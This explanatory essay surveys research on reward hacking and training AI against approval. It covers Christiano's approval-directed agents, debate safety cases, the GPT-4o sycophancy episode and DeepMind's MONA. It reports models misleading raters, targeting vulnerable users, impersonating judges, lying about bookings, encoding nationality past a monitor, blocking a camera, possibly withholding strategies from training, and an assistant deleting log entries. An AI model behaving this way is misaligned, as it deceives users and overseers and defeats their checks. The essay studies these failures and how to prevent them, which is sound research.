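*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that an evaluator that is nearly right can still produce very bad behavior if it gives some credit for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself.

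Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it can enter a preparatory state, with a reward of -1, and then go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the agent waits 100 steps on average for a chance to prepare. A full round then takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

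Suppose the evaluator likes preparation because it leads to something good, and scores it +1 instead of −1. A full round then scores about 0.21 per step, but an agent that prepares forever scores 1 per step. Training on this score favors endless preparation, whose true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities are rare enough, even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect.

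This confusion arises easily because people often prefer a step for what they expect it to lead to, while the usual way of training a reward model treats that preference as a sign that the step is good in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. The player has to pass the ladder to finish the level, but finishing ends the game, and the agent could keep collecting reward at the top indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns from professional transcripts that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good, so it keeps prompting one-minute efforts without ever curing the patient.

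The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper says its exact definition of the confusion is likely too narrow for real settings. The problem arises only when there is a rare, valuable outcome and a preliminary step that the model can repeat. An evaluator that scores only finished work should be much less prone to it, since there is nothing left to anticipate. Developers who reward partial progress to speed up training are more exposed to it.

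### Being right only where training pushes

The strongest version of the reply is consistent with all these results and requires less of the evaluator, which only has to push the model in a direction that helps. A small update raises $H$ as long as it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction in which $H$ rises fastest. The evaluator can therefore be badly wrong about behavior that training never approaches.

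Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. They require only that $E$ and $H$ have some positive correlation $c$ over the behavior of a starting policy, such as ordinary human driving. If training changes the average scores by $\Delta E$ and $\Delta H$, then

$$\frac{\Delta H}{\sigma_H} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta E}{\sigma_E} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of the two scores under the starting policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the situations and actions that were common under the starting policy. If the correlation is 0.8 and $E$ rises by one standard deviation, $H$ must have improved by at least half a standard deviation when $\chi^2$ is 1. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is negative, so the real outcome may have become worse.

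They tested a penalty based on this measure in several simulators. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Starting policy | Trained on the flawed score | Same, but kept near the starting policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

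Keeping close to known behavior turned a disastrous result into an improvement in all three environments, but in the pandemic simulator it captured little of the available gain. The table also reports the best penalty strength for each environment, and finding it requires access to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy to do well under the worst true reward that the correlation allows, and gets better worst-case results than this method.

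A model that must do things no starting policy could do can't stay close to one. The alternative is for the evaluator to keep up with the model. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, describes the case where this works best: no small number of decisions matters much, and developers keep retraining the model on the decisions it actually faces. When the work changes, the model may do badly for a while, but the new scores correct it before the losses add up. The target is to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

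$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost and $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining catches up. Since the total grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero.

This would remove the need for agreement in unscored situations, because the model would never be far from its next evaluation. But the argument assumes a perfect objective, and the mathematical guarantee holds only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks. Christiano thinks something similar should hold for networks too. He also warns that low stakes for each decision don't make the overall process safe, because if people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can get worse over thousands of small steps.

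Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, spell out what a developer would have to show. They imagine an AI research agent in a data center with no outside connection. It trains through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict decides the reward. Debates and retraining continue after deployment. The developer has to establish four things:

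- training has brought the system close to the best possible play;
- a system that plays that well gives wrong answers only rarely;
- continued training keeps the error rate low;
- the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the last of these, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming model could make errors only where the judge can't catch them. This is the right assumption for the assistant that hides only what its evaluator will miss, since it makes few errors and the evaluator catches none of them.

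They don't think anyone can make the full case yet. The biggest gap in the first claim is that a model might avoid trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training can't reinforce it, and they know of no reliable way to rule this out. A model that wanted only approval would have no reason to do this, but one that sought approval as a means to another goal might. The fourth claim also fails when a single decision could do serious damage, since retraining corrects a mistake only after the model has made it. For such decisions, the developer would need separate evidence that the model isn't behaving well merely to get through training.

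## How far better evaluators have narrowed the gap

To measure how far approval departs from real quality, researchers need a more trustworthy judgment that plays no part in training, such as an answer key. They train a model against a weaker evaluator and track how the trustworthy score changes. Many studies of better evaluators skip the training and only test how often the evaluator is right about a fixed set of answers. This takes less work, but it can make the evaluator look better than it is, because training pushes a model toward answers that the evaluator gets wrong.

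### Over-optimizing a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality rises and then falls as a policy is pushed to score well. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

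They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Simple formulas fit the gold score in both cases:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimization reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods.

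For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the best attainable gain and how far developers can optimize before quality starts to drop. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so raising $\alpha/\beta$ by 1 multiplies the peak distance by about 2.7. A better reward model can therefore let developers optimize much further before quality drops, but as long as $\beta$ is above zero, the gold score still peaks and then declines.

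Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, so each equal improvement required multiplying the number of parameters by about the same factor. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

One of their results counts against the idea that stronger models exploit an evaluator more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. This comparison of two sizes of GPT-3 is weak evidence about models that can reason about who is scoring them.

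*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated this work with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the paper's experiments. But both studies define "real quality" as a larger model's score, so neither could detect errors that the larger model shares with the smaller ones.

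### When people do the scoring

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the outputs of trained models mislead people. It used two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

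| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The programming reward didn't come directly from people, but Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

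Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's.

Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. Because this control still used reinforcement learning, it links the misleading outputs to errors in the score rather than to reinforcement learning itself. The researchers didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a more careful rater would have helped.

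A chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to exploit only some users, because it often has clues about the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In a therapy setting, only 2 percent of users gave the model good ratings for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

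An evaluator can therefore be right about almost all users and still leave a model something to gain from the rest. The experiment doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, since the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score it.

OpenAI met a related problem in GPT-4o, a model used by millions of people. The April 2025 update that made the model too agreeable had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

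It is easy to see how an extra signal can make the combined evaluator worse. Suppose the older signals favor a candid answer by 0.2, and users' ratings favor a flattering one by 0.5. If user ratings make up more than two sevenths of the total, flattery scores higher overall. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

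### A stronger judge

The simplest remedy is a more capable evaluator of the same kind. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems against a range of AI judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and they stayed fixed throughout. These are the results for the larger of the two trained models, which had 1.5 billion parameters and started at 61 percent accuracy, with three judges from one family:

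| What scored the solutions | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Final accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Answer key | – | – | 65% |

The best judge prevented the damage that the weakest one caused, but training against it did not measurably improve the model's mathematics. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions also more than doubled, which testing it before training could not have shown. The wrong solutions it still accepted were mostly fluent, with an error somewhere. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

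A judge's size also did not reliably predict its quality. Wang trained the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, against judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. Those judges ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 percent of wrong solutions. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

### Critics and debate

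Developers can keep the same judge and use a form of debate, rewarding a critic for exposing the solver's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and voted on whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic, which received $1-r$ when the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of $r$. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

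Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 percent of the time. With a critic, that behavior didn't develop, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent for training on the answer key.

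The critic introduced errors of its own. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, which the judge favored. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle mistakes. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward when they were rejected. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a second turn to rebut the critique compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

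Kenton and colleagues think debate training still leads the players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. So debate can make the solver less able to fool the judge while giving the critic an incentive to fool it.

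Several other studies tested judges without training anything against them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critique helped a weaker model label a stronger model's answers correctly when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports gains in code, logic and mathematics for three pairs of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. Some judges that failed to improve had summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it.

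*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less favorable result for AI judges. The two findings are compatible if the weaker models fell below the ability a judge needs. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate was the most successful for a given difference in skill between the overseer and the overseen model, but every method became less successful as the overseen model got stronger. These studies support using debate to label answers, but they don't show how reliable a critic or judge would remain after a model had trained against it.

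### Judging after the consequences are visible

Some errors that are hard to see in an answer become obvious in its results. The shop owner in the earlier example may accept a report that hides the midnight flaw, then notice at the end of the month that the total doesn't match the till. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o episode. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

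Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones can be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated them instead. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all the features of the products. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. For the other, an AI model simulated the purchase and its outcome, such as whether a television had the 8K resolution that the customer needed, and the rating came afterwards. (AI models played the customers and raters in training.)

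The simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to create false optimism. Without it, a rater has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well and relies on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains by exaggerating. If the simulator works from the product's actual features and ignores the chatbot's claims, exaggeration can't improve the outcome the rater sees. This holds even when the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's words don't influence those mistakes.

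Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. "True utility" here is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
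| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so ratings of immediate satisfaction would not have shown the difference. The result also comes from training a model against the improved evaluator, not just from testing the evaluator's accuracy.

The setting favored the method, because a product either has the required feature or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. Hindsight helps less when harm appears years later or when nobody can trace it back to the advice. It may also miss errors of omission. People in the study who bought nothing got no further information, so they could not have given a chatbot a lower rating for talking them out of a good purchase. Something similar happened in another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, where a model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a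 second AI filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking.

### Evaluators that improve along with the model

All the evaluators described so far stayed fixed while the model learned. In 2022 Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about using reinforcement learning only with "a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained" (Byrnes quotes and answers this remark). If the evaluator learns from each new trick, the model has less time to exploit it.

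A proposal called an oversight league aims to keep the evaluator slightly ahead of the model. It is modeled on the training of game-playing AI. The model and the evaluator train against current and past versions of each other, with the model trying to fool the evaluator and the evaluator trying to catch it. The evaluator also gets extra training to maintain its lead. The proposal assumes that even a brief lead for the model would be disastrous, because the model could use it to stay ahead. Another difficulty is that the evaluator starts with a fixed set of good examples and then learns mainly what to reject. Many standards could fit both the examples and the rejections, and the contest doesn't determine which of them people want.

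In preliminary runs of the debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the two together is essential. But the judge stayed fixed in their main experiment, so of the critic and judge, only the critic improved. Neither the solver nor the critic seemed to make much progress after about 40 percent of training, and accuracy leveled off below the accuracy achieved with the answer key.

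Byrnes takes Christiano to mean something like AI assistants that help people catch bad behavior. He grants that such assistants might keep an equally capable model from gradually moving from flattery to manipulation. But they would still miss some bad behavior, so his point that training punishes only what gets discovered would still apply. The assistants might also scheme if developers trained them the same way. The accuracy figures from debate can't settle this, because they measure how often the model misleads the judge, not its goals.

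### How much smaller the gap became

Three of these experiments trained models against both a weaker and a better evaluator and measured real results, so they allow a rough estimate of what an improvement is worth:

| Improvement | Measure | Weaker evaluator | Better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge enlarged from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Final accuracy lost compared with training on the answer key | 22 points | 4 points |
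| Critic added to a fixed judge | Peak accuracy lost compared with training on the answer key | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratings moved to after simulated outcomes | Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Better evaluators shrank the shortfall by a factor of about two to five but didn't eliminate it in any row. The 4 points in the first row are only slightly more than the sampling error, but the judge used there still accepted more than half of all wrong solutions. The second row understates the critic's value because it compares the two methods at their best. Without a critic, accuracy later fell from its peak, and a developer with no answer key wouldn't have known when to stop.

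Better evaluators substantially reduced harm, although "moving the target" fairly describes what happened to the remaining errors. Filtering replaced lies about bookings with discouragement, and the critic that stopped the solver from impersonating the judge had to be kept from winning through length alone. Still, a shopper who regrets 23 percent of decisions is much better off than one who regrets 64 percent, regardless of why the chatbot behaves as it does.

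All three measurements were possible only because someone could find out the right answer afterwards. Cotra's argument is mainly about work where nobody can, and the size of the gap in that work is still unknown.

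## Making an idealized overseer's approval the goal

If a model would still benefit from pleasing a better evaluator, developers could accept the motive to please and try to make it safe. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Approval directed agents* (2014), years before companies trained chatbots on human ratings. His agents aim only to act in ways their overseer would approve of. The overseer is idealized, with more time and help than any real rater, and judges each action before the agent takes it.

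### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, compares this rule with that of a goal-directed agent, which has a utility function $U$ for scoring outcomes:

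$$\text{approval-directed: } \arg\max_a V(a) \qquad\qquad \text{goal-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(\text{outcome})\mid a\,]$$

Here $V(a)$ is how good Hugh would consider action $a$ on reflection.

The two rules often pick the same action, since Hugh will usually rate an action by the results he expects from it. They differ when Arthur's calculations favor an action whose point Hugh wouldn't see. A goal-directed Arthur would take it anyway, but an approval-directed Arthur wouldn't, so his decisions can only be as good as the weaker judge, Arthur or Hugh, can recognize. This is less of a limit than it sounds, because Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second.

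In *Act based agents*, Christiano groups this design with agents that do what the user would do and agents that serve the user's short-term preferences, and calls them all "act-based".

### One decision under both designs

Suppose the shop's assistant again discovers that its program skips sales made after midnight, and has no time to fix it. It can report the flaw or say nothing. It can also delete the late-night entries from the till's log, so that the log matches the program's total, and report that everything balances.

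One version of the assistant is goal-directed. Its developers wrote its goal as making the owner as satisfied as possible with the accounts at the end of the month. The other version takes whichever action the owner would rate highest if somebody explained it to the owner now. The scores might look like this:

| Action | Owner's satisfaction at the end of the month | Owner's rating of the action beforehand |
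|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 6 | 8 |
| Say nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Delete the log entries and report that everything balances | 9 | 0 |

The goal-directed assistant deletes the entries, while the approval-directed one reports the flaw. Deleting the entries makes the owner happy only by deceiving them, and an owner who rates the plan beforehand hasn't been deceived yet.

Let $R(h,a)$ be the rating that an owner in state of mind $h$ gives to action $a$. Let $h_0$ be the owner's present state and $h_a$ the state after the action. An agent that wants approval after the fact maximizes $R(h_a,a)$, which it can do by choosing a better action or one that changes the owner's state of mind. An approval-directed agent maximizes $R(h_0,a)$, so it gains nothing by changing that state.

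A goal-directed assistant with a perfectly written goal would also leave the log alone. The approval-directed design is meant to help when the developers have left something out of the goal, but it relies on a good explanation. If the owner only hears that the assistant plans to "synchronize the till log", the third action might well get an 8.

### What the overseer no longer needs to know

To judge outcomes correctly, an overseer would need to know what a good future looks like. *Abstract approval-direction* points out that this could mean evaluating billions of years of history, in worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. An overseer can judge an action well enough to guide an agent while knowing only what the agent knows.

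In Christiano's example, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence makes box A 70 percent likely to contain it. An overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time to think would prefer box A, so an agent that predicts the overseer's opinion picks the same box as an agent that wants the diamond. The overseer doesn't need to know where the diamond is, so one only slightly more capable than the agent might be enough.

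Developers would also not have to settle on a final goal, or on a theory of rational choice that handles infinities and tiny probabilities correctly. If their current theory called for a repugnant action, the overseer would disapprove of that action. An agent with a slightly wrong final goal has a reason to resist being switched off, but an approval-directed agent shuts down if its overseer would rate that action highest.

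Christiano expects most mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur should become lackadaisical rather than hostile. *Act based agents* adds that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. This is more reassuring about errors an agent makes by accident than about errors it would find by looking for high ratings.

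There is also a limit to how far the overseer can be idealized. Christiano worries that a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that it was a simulation. He prefers to ask what someone would say after a few hours at a desk.

### Letting the agent help its overseer

An overseer who knows more than the agent can still mislead it by rating carelessly. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes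 it. Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, which is easier if he understands what Arthur is unsure about.

The more serious problem is an overseer who knows less than the agent. Christiano's answer is to strengthen the overseer with the agent's own help, which he calls bootstrapping:

1. Hugh starts by overseeing a weak Arthur, and thinks hard about each small decision.
2. Arthur learns from these ratings and becomes useful as an assistant.
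3. Hugh consults Arthur when rating further actions, so his ratings improve.
4. Arthur learns from the better ratings, and the cycle repeats.

Hugh needs to rate only some of the actions Arthur proposes. The system sometimes pauses so that Hugh can rate an action, and it uses his ratings to train a model that predicts how he would rate the rest.

In Cotra's cartoon of schoolchildren judged by older schoolchildren, the chain of judges ends with the best-informed people the company can hire. Christiano's chain has no fixed end, because the overseer improves along with the agent. But each overseer relies on the agent's advice, which the agent chooses, like its other actions, to win approval. If Arthur can slant an answer in a way that Hugh and the earlier versions of Arthur can't detect, the next overseer inherits the mistake. If each round spoiled 1 percent of the judgments that were still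 sound, and no later round repaired them, about 60 percent would be sound after fifty rounds. A stronger overseer might correct old mistakes, though, and then errors wouldn't build up this way.

*Abstract approval-direction* treats this as a big open question. To collect real ratings, developers have to carry out the reflection instead of imagining it, perhaps by having a person work with existing AI systems for a week. Christiano doesn't know whether that would inform the person well enough.

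### Approval as a signal, an aim or a filter

Approval can enter an AI system in different places, and discussions of "training for approval" often run them together.

- **Training signal:** the evaluator's rating changes the model's weights. The model may have no idea that an evaluator exists.
- **Aim:** the model makes plans in order to get a high rating. This is what Christiano proposes, and it requires the model to have some idea of its overseer.
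- **Filter:** a separate program predicts how the overseer would rate each proposed action and blocks the ones with low predictions. The model that proposes the actions can have any aim.

The harm from an overseer's mistake depends on whether its approval is used as a filter, a goal or a training signal. Suppose one possible plan in 100,000 is harmful but would fool the overseer into rating it above every honest plan. If an assistant proposes a single plan without trying to fool anyone, the chance that a filter passes such a plan is 1 in 100,000. If the assistant's goal is the highest rating and it compares a million plans, it will almost certainly find and choose one of the harmful ones. A training signal has no effect on such plans until the model happens to try one, and then it makes similar plans more likely.

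Developers can also turn a filter into a search by accident. If the assistant writes a thousand proposals and the system carries out the one with the highest predicted rating, this is best-of-n sampling, which exploits a flawed reward model even though nobody trained the assistant against it.

### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a grader's approval is the wrong aim for a planning agent, even if the grader is very good. Suppose developers want an agent that makes diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce and have the agent look for the plan with the highest grade. In Turner's view, this agent cares about grades, not diamonds. It gains by finding plans that the grader overrates, so the grader has to avoid overrating any plan the agent can think of, and the agent is always working against the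 grader. Turner applies this criticism to approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions.

Turner objects to making a high grade the agent's goal, not to grading plans as such. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is using the feeling as a grade, but isn't pursuing the feeling itself. If they learned that the plan felt good only because of a flaw in their judgment, they would drop it, whereas an agent that wants a high grade would still want the plan.

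Rating actions in advance stops the assistant from gaining by deceiving the owner later, but the assistant could still word its proposal so that reading it clouds the owner's judgment and makes the rating wrong. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that an agent would optimize its actions in this way if developers used real ratings, and that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

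One reply to Turner, similar to the objection to Byrnes, is that the overseer's mistakes only have to be too hard for this particular agent to find. The overseer could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. A second reply is that teaching an agent to value diamonds directly has much the same problem. If the developers mistake photographs of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them, it may learn to value photographs. Turner answers that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because the agent isn't searching for the mistakes in them.

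Turner seems right about how the two agents would behave once they existed. An agent that values grades has a reason to look for errors in the grader's judgment, while one that values diamonds has a reason to avoid errors in its own. But the replies are about how developers would produce either agent, which would probably require good evaluators in both cases. Turner's argument therefore counts more against making approval the agent's goal than against using approval as a training signal.

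Christiano proposes a different defense, making the agent's thinking approval-directed too. The overseer wouldn't approve of the agent looking for ways to exploit the ratings, so the agent wouldn't start looking. The agent can't check every step of its thinking this way, because each check takes further steps, so Christiano accepts that the lowest-level steps would follow instructions or rules of thumb. IssaRice's page of wiki notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects doubts about whether this works. One is that nobody has specified what such an agent would do instead of maximizing a score, so the design might turn back into maximization, with the same problems.

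### Getting the aim into the model

This assumes that developers can give a model the aim they intend. Christiano at first thought they couldn't do so by selecting among black-box agents by their behavior, because that gives only crude control over how an agent uses its intelligence. He later withdrew this conclusion and wrote that developers could probably build approval-directed agents even with powerful search or gradient descent, though he still regarded it as a problem to work on.

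A model may not learn the intended aim. The owner's ratings are stored as numbers in a file, and a model trained on them might come to aim at what the owner would think on reflection, or at the number in the file. The two match as long as nobody tampers with the file. A model with the second aim would edit the file if it could, even if the owner would disapprove, because it doesn't care what the owner thinks. The protection therefore depends entirely on the model having learned the first aim. Turner also doubts that reward usually teaches a model to want the evaluator's approval at all. If Turner is right, developers might find it hard to make an approval-directed agent.

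### Training on foresight alone

Developers can borrow part of Christiano's proposal without giving the model any particular aim. They can have an overseer judge each action by its expected usefulness and train the model on that judgment, ignoring what happens afterwards. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and they cite approval-directed agents as a similar idea.

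Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. At step $t$, it favors the action that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>t} r(s_j,a_j)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $r$ the reward. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's forecast:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. In practice, the developers split each training episode into single steps and update the model on each separately.

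The method targets cheating that takes several steps, where no single step would earn the reward. In one of the experiments, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose an evaluator checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are varied, so repetitive and varied tests both score 1. The program then scores 1 on the repetitive tests or 0.7 on the varied ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of repetitive tests with a total of 2 instead of 1.7, and so encourages it. Under MONA both kinds of test earn 1, so the model gains nothing by writing repetitive ones, even though the evaluator still doesn't check for variety.

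### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid with movable boxes.

| Task | How the agent could cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write trivial tests | Repeated one trivial test ten times | Wrote better programs, judged by separate tests |
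| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | Hid it in the tone of the summary | Decided without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in a second box | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the programming task, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. The other model had learned to write programs that returned a constant, which was enough to pass the trivial tests it wrote for itself.

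The loan task shows how cheating can get past a monitor. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although a monitor penalized any mention of nationality and found almost none. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the switch had little effect on its performance.

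In the third environment, the researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already cheated every time. The agent unlearned the cheating, so MONA can remove this behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

### Why the overseer must not wait for results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its forecast. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run. They gave the model's summary to a separate, unchanging copy of Gemini, had it make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy.

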